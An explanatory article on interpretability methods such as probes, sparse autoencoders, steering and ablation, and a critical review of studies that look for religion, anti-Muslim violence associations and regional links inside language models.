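# Locating religion, violence, geography and political stance inside language models

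## What does it mean to locate a concept inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers the network computes with, and nobody can tell what the model has learned just by reading them. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In one branch of it, researchers pick a human concept, a category people already have a word for, and search the network for something that tracks it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of this work to 2016–2019, when the categories were mostly linguistic, such as parts of syntax, semantic roles and sentence length.

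Researchers now apply the same tools to religion, violence, geography and political stance, where the findings matter more. A developer who could find where a model associates a religion with violence might be able to remove the association. An auditor who could measure a model's political lean from its internals would not have to rely on its answers to a questionnaire. But "locating" a concept can mean showing that the model contains the information, that the information is in one particular place, or that the model uses it, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

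### One sentence through a transformer

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, the pieces of text in its fixed vocabulary. We assume here that each word in "This is a mosque" is one token, though rarer words often split into several. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-2, an older family of open models from Meta, this list has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

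Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each block computes something from the current list x and adds the result to x without overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the list of numbers at one chosen point, such as at the token "mosque" after layer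 15.

Attention is the only step at which one token's numbers can affect another's. Each attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel; a 7-billion-parameter model may have about a thousand across all its layers. A head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, then copies a transformed part of their residual streams, in proportion to those weights, into the current token's stream. So at "mosque" a head can bring in information from "This", "is" and "a", but the numbers at "a" cannot depend on "mosque". Most researchers therefore take their activation at the last token of a text, which can draw on the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in three models the last token separated their labelled texts better than the maximum over all tokens did.

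The feed-forward block processes each position separately, using units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, passes it through a nonlinear function, scales a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the list of numbers at "mosque" into a probability for each possible next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, recording the residual stream for these four words once per layer produces about half a million numbers.

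### Concepts as directions

Islam probably doesn't correspond to any one of those numbers. In the residual stream, no single coordinate has a special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Neurons do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but a neuron in a large language model seldom matches one clean concept.

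Most work in the area assumes instead that a concept is a direction, that is, a particular mixture of all the coordinates. On this picture an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the text:

h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Researchers measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting the activation onto the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For example, with two dimensions instead of 4,096, an activation (2, 1) and a direction (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The best-known support for the idea that concepts correspond to directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

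A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores the extra concepts along directions that are only almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this, by training a network to compress five inputs into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important inputs when all five were active most of the time, but began to store more of them, with some interference, when each was rarely active. For example, if the directions for two concepts have a cosine of 0.1, a text with strength 10 on one will show a false strength of 1 on the other. Such interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once.

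Superposition would also explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. If each concept's direction involves many neurons, each neuron takes part in many concepts and might respond to mosques, tax law and a line of Python. It is less certain how far the toy result applies to real models, and the researchers who produced it thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) list the hypothesis's assumptions: activations break down into independent parts, the parts are directions, only a few are active at a time, and they outnumber the dimensions. They cite a published counterexample but still treat the hypothesis as a useful framework. Everything below relies on at least some of these assumptions.

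### Searching with labels: probes

A linear probe is a regression or classifier from activations to labels. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 sentences about places of worship and labels each one 1 if the place is Islamic and 0 if not. She runs them through the model and saves the activation at the last token after a given layer. That gives a table A with 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and a column of labels Y. Ridge regression, the kind of probe in Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, finds the weights W that bring AW close to Y without growing large:

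Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error, the second penalises big weights, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty is needed because, with 4,096 weights and 2,000 labels, an unpenalised regression can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled. So researchers choose λ by cross-validation and judge the probe only on texts it has not seen. The result is a direction, Ŵ, and a score for how well it predicts the labels.

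*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a further guard against memorisation from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They gave every word type a random label, trained the same sort of probe to predict those labels, and subtracted the accuracy on this task from the accuracy on the real one. If a probe does well on both tasks, we learn more about its capacity than about the model.

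There is a much cruder way to get a direction from the same data. Average the activations of the Islamic texts, average the others, and subtract:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This difference in means involves no fitting, and it ignores how much the activations vary within each group. A probe takes that variation into account. Say the two averages differ by (2, 2), but within each group the first coordinate is noisy, with a variance of 4, while the second has a variance of 1. The difference in means weights both coordinates equally. A classifier that corrects for the noise divides each difference by its variance, arrives at (0.5, 2), and so relies four times as much on the quiet coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker join the two in one formula, up to a rescaling to unit length:

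w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance within the groups. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w points along the difference in means. When λ is small, the correction for noise dominates. (Ridge regression on two classes belongs to the same family once the data are centred.) The choice of λ matters because detecting a concept and changing it favour different ends of this range. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For both concepts, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that changed the output best, and steering worked better nearer the difference in means. A study that fits an excellent probe and then steers with it may well be using the wrong direction.

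Reports on probes often use three scores. One is R-squared, which suits labels that are quantities, such as latitude. It is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the labels' squared distances from their average. Suppose three cities are at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and a probe predicts 14, 30 and 46. The squared errors sum to 32 and the squared distances from the average sum to 800, so R-squared is 1 − 32/800 = 0.96. Predicting 30 for every city would give an R-squared of 0, and predictions with a larger sum of squared errors would give a negative value.

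Spearman correlation depends only on the order. If four politicians stand in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 from left to right and a probe places them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences in rank sum to 2 and the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for the three cities above have a perfect Spearman correlation of 1 but an R-squared of about −2.8, because they are in the right order but far from the true values.

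For yes-or-no labels, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two violent texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the violent text scores higher in three of the four possible violent-harmless pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), and the AUC is 0.75. AUC does not show where to draw the line between yes and no.

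### Searching without labels: sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts the researcher thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels on a very large set of activations from ordinary text. It learns a dictionary of directions, which researchers call features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them.

The SAE is itself a small neural network, trained separately while the language model stays fixed. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and its decoder builds an approximation x̂ from them:

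f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises a reconstruction loss together with a penalty on the total strength of the features:

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ|fᵢ|

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the sparsity penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. Raising β leaves fewer features active for any text but loses more information in the reconstruction. Lowering it does the opposite, so there is no correct setting. Some SAEs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly by keeping the K strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

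Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, is a collection of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. They cover four positions in each of the 32 layers at two dictionary sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 features. In the paper's tests, the Top-K version reconstructed activations at least as well as the penalised version, using around 50 active features per activation instead of around 150. It therefore turns an activation of some 4,000 numbers, none of which means much alone, into a list of about 50 features.

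At that point the features are only index numbers, and someone has to work out what each one represents. The usual method is to collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they share. Another is to compute which output words the feature's direction makes more likely. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model reads the example texts and writes a label for each feature, though these labels are "imperfect".

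Most people encounter the result on Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as an open-source platform with a public database of features, activations and explanations, and tools for steering models in the browser. Each feature has its own page, which shows the texts that activate it most, the output words it makes more or less likely, and a machine-written label. Visitors can also type in a sentence to see whether the feature responds. One page, for example, covers feature 26625 in a 131,000-feature Llama Scope dictionary for layer 15. Its examples come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, and its label, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities".

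To find Islam in an SAE, a researcher can search the descriptions of its features, or run texts about Islam and other subjects through the SAE and compare which features activate. Both methods can find only features the SAE has learned. It may have a single feature for Islam, a dozen narrower ones (mosques, Ramadan, Arabic names) or nothing recognisable, whereas a probe for Islam always yields a direction because it is fitted to labelled examples. A second SAE trained on the same model may also divide the concept into different features.

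### Changing the activation: steering and ablation

Probes and SAEs only observe. In an intervention the researcher edits the activation while the model is running and watches what happens to the output. What goes in is a direction v, from a probe, a difference in means or an SAE, along with a set of prompts. What comes out is a change in behaviour. Steering adds the direction with some strength α, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

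steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

In the earlier example, the activation (2, 1) had a concept strength of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the strength to 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), where the strength is exactly 0. SAE features can be adjusted in the same way. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes how to encode the activation, turn the "cats" feature up or down, decode, and put the altered reconstruction back into the model. Since the decoder is linear, turning a feature up by α adds α times its column of D to the reconstruction.

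Zero may be the wrong target for an ablation. If ordinary texts unrelated to the concept have a strength of 5 along v, setting it to 0 produces an activation unlike anything the model normally computes. *SteeringSafety* (2025) therefore includes a variant of ablation that resets the strength to the average of the negative examples.

A raw α also means little on its own, because activations differ enormously in size between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model, so an added vector that is large for Llama would have little effect on Gemma. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) addresses this by reporting the length of the added vector relative to the typical size of the residual stream at that layer.

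A strong enough push along almost any direction will change the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure how far each intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and compare directions only at an equal shift. A random direction of the same strength is a control that takes less work. Without either control, a steering result is hard to interpret.

### Decodable, localised, used

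A good probe score on unseen texts is evidence that information about the concept is decodable, meaning that one can recover it from the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many different probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. The score alone cannot show which of those directions, if any, affects the model's output.

A stronger claim is that the information sits in one identifiable place, such as a layer, a head, a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature. Probing every layer and picking the best one does not establish this. The residual stream is cumulative, so whatever layer 5 adds is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it, and a probe can succeed many layers after the information was computed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives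 an example from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A probe with access to all 4,096 numbers was saturated at every layer, so it gave no indication of where to look. A probe restricted to a single direction did better, but it was still informative from layer 0 to layer 15, whereas intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. To localise a concept, researchers have to show that it can be read or changed in one place and much less so elsewhere.

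The third claim is that the model uses the information, and only intervention tests this directly. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed what a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports their finding that probe accuracy need not correlate with importance to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes read the count easily from certain final-layer activations, yet swapping in activations from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count there.

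Ablation is better evidence than steering that a model uses a direction when processing ordinary text, because ablation removes only what was already present. Successful steering shows that pushing the model's activations along a direction changes its output, but this can happen even if the direction plays no part in ordinary text. An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model isn't using the information, since it may hold a second copy along another direction.

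## Do models hold religions as separate concepts, and is Islam tied to violence?

Researchers first suspected that language models tie Islam to violence because of the text the models generated. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" are among the 40 words that the model favoured most for Islam. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, then had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Sixty-six of the completions were violent, compared with 13–15% when the prompt was about Christians. They counted a completion as violent if it contained any of 26 strings, such as "bomb" or "shot". This rule is crude and would count a phrase like "two shots of vodka", but they applied it to every religion, so it can't easily explain so wide a gap. In an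 analogy test, the model matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

A developer might train a model to avoid completions that link Islam to violence but leave the association in its activations, where an auditor who reads only the outputs would miss it. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (Simbeck and Mahran, 2025) examines activations to find out whether a model encodes each religion as a distinct and coherent concept, whether Islam overlaps with violence more than other religions do, and which parts of the world the model links to each religion.

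### Counting shared features

Simbeck and Mahran studied five open models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b, Gemma-2-9b, its instruction-tuned version (Gemma-2-9b-IT) and Llama-3.1-8B. They used existing SAEs available through Neuronpedia, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features.

They chose 13 terms each for Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism, and 12 for Judaism. For Islam the terms include "mosque", "quran", "ramadan", "muslim", "halal" and "burka". Another 12 terms represent violence: "terrorist", "militant", "radical", "extremist", "attack", "bombing", "bomb", "gun", "weapon", "terror attack", "massacre" and "shooting". They put each term into a short sentence, such as "This is a mosque", and used the platform's API to find the 20 features that the sentence activated most strongly. They also kept the example texts that activate those features most.

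To measure how coherent a religion is inside a model, they counted the features that its own prompts had in common. To measure its link with violence, they pooled all the features from the religion's prompts, did the same for the violence prompts, and counted the features in both pools. (They first tried cosine similarity between the feature lists but found it too noisy, because each list contains so few of the available features.) The raw overlaps differ a lot between models, so they also computed a Violence Association Index:

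index = 100 × (features the religion shares with violence) / (average of that number over the five religions)

In Gemma-2-2b, the overlaps with violence are 37 for Christianity, 45 for Islam, 37 for Judaism, 37 for Buddhism and 36 for Hinduism. The index sets each model's own average, here 38.4, to 100, so Islam scores 100 × 45/38.4 = 117 and the other religions score between 94 and 96. These scores compare religions within one model, so they can't be used to tell whether Gemma ties religion in general to violence more than Llama does.

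| Shared features (index in brackets) | Gemma-2-2b | Gemma-2-9b | Gemma-2-9b-IT | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity, own prompts | 40 | 17 | 40 | 51 | 13 |
| Islam, own prompts | 39 | 16 | 36 | 46 | 11 |
| Judaism, own prompts | 37 | 17 | 37 | 45 | 11 |
| Buddhism, own prompts | 43 | 17 | 43 | 60 | 16 |
| Hinduism, own prompts | 37 | 16 | 41 | 61 | 19 |
| Christianity and violence | 37 (96) | 17 (94) | 24 (94) | 35 (94) | 11 (100) |
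| Islam and violence | 45 (117) | 22 (122) | 28 (110) | 42 (113) | 12 (109) |
| Judaism and violence | 37 (96) | 17 (94) | 27 (106) | 35 (94) | 11 (100) |
| Buddhism and violence | 37 (96) | 17 (94) | 24 (94) | 36 (96) | 11 (100) |
| Hinduism and violence | 36 (94) | 17 (94) | 24 (94) | 38 (102) | 10 (90) |

Islam has the highest index in all five models, which is the best evidence in the paper. If the religions were interchangeable and the models independent, Islam would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of coming first in all five. But the models aren't independent, because three belong to the Gemma family and all five received the same word lists. If one of the 13 Islamic terms, such as "burka", happens to activate features that the violence prompts also activate, it may well do so in every model.

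Some of the leads are also only one feature, and the index makes them look much more solid than they are. In Llama-3.1-8B, Islam's index of 109 comes from sharing 12 features with violence, compared with 11 for Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism. In Gemma-2-9b-IT, Islam shares 28 and Judaism 27.

The choice of violence terms could matter as much as the choice of religious ones. At least seven of the 12 violence terms concern terrorism or extremism, and none concern robbery or domestic violence. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) gives a reason to expect this to raise the score for Islam. Among completions in which the character in the prompt committed the crime, 32 violent ones involved Muslims, 9 Christians and 8 Hindus. Bombs and terrorism appeared only with Muslim characters, whereas armed robbery and domestic violence were fairly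 independent of religion. A longer list with more everyday violence might therefore produce a smaller difference between religions, whether or not violence is a single concept.

### What the sentence frame contributes

In Gemma-2-9b, Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism each share exactly 17 features with violence. The four counts would be unlikely to match if they reflected each religion's connection to terrorism. Each religion's prompts also share almost the same number of features with one another, 16 or 17. The more likely explanation is that all the prompts begin with the same words, and that those words account for most of the shared features.

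The model's architecture makes some overlap between the feature lists for "This is a mosque" and "This is a bomb" almost unavoidable. The activations at "This", "is" and "a" are identical in both sentences, because the last word can't affect them. If the API ranks features by their highest activation anywhere in the sentence, any feature that responds strongly to these words will be on both lists. Even at the final word, some features may respond to the form of the sentence, a short statement identifying an object, whatever the object is.

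Simbeck and Mahran knew that the frame would add something. They adopted it because single keywords had given less stable features, and they argue that its background noise falls equally on all categories and can be averaged out. The first half of that argument is plausible, though their examples include both "This is a church" and "This is the Quran", so the frame isn't quite constant. The second half doesn't follow, because nothing in the index removes the noise. Suppose the frame contributes c features to every overlap, a religion shares s further features with violence, and the average of s over the five religions is s̄. Then

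index = 100 × (c + s) / (c + s̄)

The constant c appears in both the numerator and the denominator and doesn't cancel. When c is large, the index is close to 100 for every religion, whatever the values of s.

This flaw may make the relative difference between Islam and the other religions look smaller than it is. If c is 17 in Gemma-2-9b, Islam shares 5 further features with violence and the other religions share none, a starker contrast than 122 against 94. If c is 36 in Gemma-2-2b, the remainder is 9 for Islam, 1 each for Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism, and 0 for Hinduism. If c is 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, the remainder is 2 for Islam and at most 1 for any other religion. But the finding then depends on between two and nine features per model, and its meaning depends on what those features represent, which Simbeck and Mahran don't say.

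The paper has no significance tests and no control set of neutral prompts, such as "This is a chair" and "This is a lamp". With such a set, one could remove the features these prompts activate from every list and count again. A simple significance test would be to shuffle the 64 religious terms among the five groups a few thousand times and record how often some group leads the others by as much as Islam does. Leaving out one term at a time would show whether the result depends on a single word. Neither test would require much computing, since the lists of features already exist.

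Two of the figures for Gemma-2-9b also contradict each other. Simbeck and Mahran report that all the religious prompts together activated 18 unique features in this model, but that the Islamic prompts, which are a subset of them, share 22 features with the violence prompts. Even the 18 is hard to reconcile with a procedure that stores the top 20 features for each prompt, although they mention that some prompts activated fewer than 20. Perhaps one row of their table counts something other than its label indicates. Until someone works out which, the result for Gemma-2-9b, the model in which Islam has its highest index, is unreliable.

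### Are the religions separate?

Simbeck and Mahran conclude that all five religions have similar internal cohesion and that the models treat religion as stable rather than diffuse. Prompts about the same religion do tend to activate the same features, but so would prompts about furniture if the frame supplies most of the features. For a religion to be a separate concept, its prompts have to share more features with one another than with prompts about other religions. The paper doesn't report that comparison. For example, it doesn't count the features that "mosque" and "synagogue" have in common.

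The overlap between religions can be partly worked out from the feature counts. In Gemma-2-2b, the Christian prompts have 40 features in common, the Buddhist prompts have 43, and all the religious prompts together activated 51. If these are counts of distinct features, then at least 40 + 43 − 51 = 32 features must belong to both religions. Most of the features that make Christianity coherent on this measure therefore also make Buddhism coherent. GPT-2 small has 145 features for all religions combined, so the religions could differ, but the same arithmetic can't show whether they do.

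The counts also depend on how many SAE collections Simbeck and Mahran used. They list three for Gemma-2-2b, two each for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-9b-IT, and one each for Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. The two models with a single collection have the lowest overlaps within religions, between 11 and 19, while the other three range from 36 to 61. Simbeck and Mahran suggest that Gemma-2-9b's low numbers may reflect "efficient abstraction" that reduces differentiation between religions. It seems at least as likely that the numbers are low because a single collection has fewer features to count.

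Probes can show directly whether a model's activations distinguish one group from another. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) trained probes on many models to recognise which identity groups a text mentions or targets, using final-layer activations averaged over all tokens. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that guesses scores the share of positive examples. For Llama models, the average score was 0.91 on StereoSet, a set of handcrafted stereotypical statements, but 0.54 on CrowS-Pairs, another handcrafted set, and 0.46 on Jigsaw, a large collection of real online comments. It was about 0.2 on two other sets, both of hateful posts.

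Part of this drop probably comes from the labels, which human annotators often disagree about, and from groups that are rare in the data. Still, the same group could score well on one dataset and poorly on another, and Schröder and colleagues found no pattern that held across datasets. A nonlinear probe did no better overall, so nonlinear encoding isn't a good general explanation for the low scores. Schröder and colleagues give no separate results for religious groups, so the most we can apply to religion is that a model's activations can separate groups cleanly in tidy example sentences but much less cleanly in ordinary text. Simbeck and Mahran's prompts are all tidy example sentences.

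"Religion" may also cover several things that a model represents differently. A text can mention Hinduism, describe a Hindu person, or speak from a Hindu point of view. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes datasets for the last. In one, the model has to answer yes-or-no questions as a believer in karma, reincarnation and the authority of the Vedas would, and in the contrasting condition it has to choose answers that don't fit Hindu beliefs. A direction computed from that contrast represents professing a faith, so it may not match the features for "This is a mandir", which at best represent a topic.

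### What the shared features might be

A feature that responds to both Islam and violence, and is unrelated to the sentence frame, still need not be a stereotype. Neuronpedia lists a feature of Gemma-2B-IT, an older model than the Gemma-2 versions in the study, with the machine-written label "phrases related to hate crimes based on religion". If the label is right, a report of arson at a mosque would activate it. Such a feature could appear on both the Islam list and the violence list because the model was trained on text about attacks on Muslims. Neuronpedia labels another feature at the same layer of that model "references to religion". That feature would raise the overlap between religions without any connection to violence.

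Other innocent explanations are possible, such as a feature for news from the Middle East, which "mecca" and "bombing" might both activate. A count doesn't distinguish these features from one that represents Muslims as dangerous. Telling them apart requires reading the texts that activate each feature most. Simbeck and Mahran had those texts and searched them automatically.

For each religion and model, they collected the texts that activated the top 20 features of every prompt and calculated what share contained at least one of 12 crime words, including "terrorism", "crime", "violence", "attack", "radical" and "bomb".

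| Texts with a crime word | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 1.87% | 2.02% | 1.82% | 1.73% | 1.87% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 2.77% | 2.98% | 2.75% | 2.73% | 2.68% |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 2.44% | 3.46% | 2.20% | 2.12% | 2.65% |
| GPT-2 small | 6.43% | 6.88% | 6.74% | 6.72% | 7.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.52% | 3.23% | 2.54% | 3.26% | 4.44% |

Islam has the highest share in the three Gemma models. Hinduism has the highest share in GPT-2 small (7.13%, against 6.88% for Islam) and in Llama-3.1-8B (4.44%, against 3.23% for Islam). Buddhism is also slightly ahead of Islam in Llama. So the keyword search and the index give different results for which religion is closest to violence in two of the five models, although both start from the same features.

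Most of the differences are too small to interpret. Each share is based on about 7,000 to 24,000 texts. The gap between Islam and Christianity in Gemma-2-2b is 0.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.13 if every text is treated as an independent draw. In Gemma-2-9b the gap is 0.21 and the standard error 0.24. Hinduism's lead over Islam in GPT-2 small is also about one standard error. Only Islam's lead in Gemma-2-9b-IT and Hinduism's lead in Llama-3.1-8B stand out on this rough test, each at around four standard errors.

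The real uncertainty is greater because the texts are not independent. A feature's example texts resemble one another, which is why they activate it, and many are probably counted more than once. Christianity has 9,675 texts in Gemma-2-9b. If the religious prompts in that model activated 18 features in total and each text were counted once, there would be more than 500 texts per feature. Simbeck and Mahran more likely counted a feature's texts again for every prompt that activated it, since 13 prompts with 20 features each would need only about 37 texts per feature. One unusual feature shared by several prompts could then noticeably shift a religion's percentage.

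The paper suggests that the result for Hinduism reflects training data in which religion and regional political conflict occur together. This is possible, but the paper doesn't test it. Several of the Hindu terms, such as "yajna" and "murti", are rare in English, so the features may be responding to the fragments a model splits them into. "Radical" and "attack" are common in texts about chemistry, medicine and sport, so a match with the crime list doesn't have to involve crime.

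### Religions and regions

Simbeck and Mahran searched the same texts for place names in seven regions. Europe and North America came up most often, with fairly similar numbers for all five religions. Asian places came up most for Hinduism and Buddhism, and Middle Eastern places came up most for Islam. Africa and South America had fewer mentions, and Australia had almost none. The paper presents these results in a bar chart without the underlying numbers, so readers can't check how large the differences are.

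Part of the pattern comes from the word lists. "Mecca" is both one of the 13 prompts for Islam and a keyword for the Middle East. A feature that activates on "This is mecca" will probably have example texts that mention Mecca, and each of these counts as evidence that the model associates Islam with the Middle East. Christianity has a milder version of the same problem, because "pope" is a prompt and "vatican" is a keyword for Europe.

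The lists place some countries in two regions. Iran counts for both Asia and the Middle East, and Egypt, Sudan, Libya and Mauritania count for both the Middle East and Africa. Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan count for both Europe and Asia, and "georgia" also matches the American state. The lists also treat nationalities unevenly. "American", a very common word in English text, counts for North America, but "chinese" isn't on the list for Asia.

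The prominence of Europe and North America could reflect the example texts rather than anything the models have learned about religion. The texts come from English-language collections, in which those regions are presumably common whatever the subject. Randomly chosen features would provide a baseline for checking this, but the study didn't include one. Simbeck and Mahran also didn't compare their counts with figures on where each religion's followers live, although one of their research questions was how closely the two correspond. The associations of Hinduism and Buddhism with Asia, and of Islam with the Middle East, are what one would have guessed, so they are probably real. But the method adds little to that guess, and it can't show how closely a model's associations follow the actual distribution of believers.

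### Religion in other studies of model internals

No other study has repeated this comparison of five religions with better controls. Several studies from 2026 include religion among other categories and are relevant to whether the method was promising.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared two ways of finding neurons behind biased answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4b and Olmo-3-7B. They studied seven kinds of bias, including religion, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. One method selects neurons that are active on one type of biased sentence, such as stereotypes about religion, and seldom on anything else. Simbeck and Mahran took a similar approach with features.

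The other method looks at what a neuron contributes to the answer. Gamboa and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, blanked out the group, and had the model fill it in. In one example the blank is the subject of "are always too sensitive about things", and the candidates are "Women" and "Men". The difference between the probabilities of the more and the less stereotypical answer, P(d₁) − P(d₂), measures the bias. They then raised a neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value w in m small steps, and added up how sensitive the difference was to the neuron at each step:

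score = (w/m) Σₖ ∂[P(d₁ | kw/m) − P(d₂ | kw/m)] / ∂w, for k = 1 to m

A neuron with a high score pushes the model towards the stereotypical answer.

Gamboa and colleagues tested both sets of neurons by setting them to zero and asking the model questions that a short context leaves open, so that "unknown" is the correct answer. Silencing the neurons with high scores reduced the bias measure by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo. Silencing the neurons that were merely active on biased text reduced it by 20%, 1% and 5%. The measure is imperfect because it also falls if the model answers "unknown" more often for any other reason. But the difference between the two sets is a reason for caution about Simbeck and Mahran's approach, since components that are active when a model reads about a group may have little to do with how it treats that group. Gamboa and colleagues also found that the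 neurons for gender, nationality and social class, but not those for religion, overlapped most with the neurons for other kinds of bias.

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, had much less success with silencing. He trained a probe on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B to tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones, with religion as one of four domains. He then estimated how much each attention head, and each unit within the most important heads, contributed to the probe's accuracy. The information was concentrated in a small subset of units, but zeroing them had a minimal effect on how likely the models were to produce stereotypes.

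The two results may differ because D'Souza selected units that a probe relied on, whereas the more effective method in the other study selected neurons that the model's own answers depended on. A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use in its answers. D'Souza's models were also smaller, which may have contributed to the difference.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied bias between in-groups and out-groups using the kind of control that is missing from the work on Islam and violence. They wrote 660 prompts for 165 identities in 16 domains, including religion, and measured whether GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B continued sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". They then looked for the connections between model components that carried this difference. When they replaced the activity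 along the most important connections with activity from altered prompts, the bias fell. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random connections, and the bias fell less.

But the same intervention substantially damaged the models' grammar judgements, common-sense reasoning and general text prediction. Prama and colleagues conclude that the connections support general language processing as well as the bias. The important connections also changed when they fine-tuned the models. Their pooled results can't show whether religious associations behave in the same way, but if they do, a list of features that tie Islam to violence might no longer be accurate after the next round of training.

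Only one of these studies traces the effect of a specifically Islamic cue, and it is about finance. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (2026) used questions with four options, a correct and an incorrect one under Western financial rules and the same under Islamic rules. Sometimes a model chose the correct Western option at first, then switched to the incorrect Islamic one when the prompt included a cue, such as a keyword or the user's religion, occupation, location or name. For these cases, in eight open models, the study reran the prompt with the cue and replaced the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, with the one from the prompt without the cue.

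In a representative set of results for the keyword cue, the original answer began to return at a point between 67% and 84% of the way through the layers. Beyond that point, the replacement restored it in 59% to 96% of cases. These results are causal evidence that an Islamic cue changes how a model answers, and they indicate roughly where the answer is settled. They don't locate a concept of Islam, because replacing the whole residual stream late in the network carries over everything the model has computed so far, including its choice of answer. The original answer must therefore return by the last layer.

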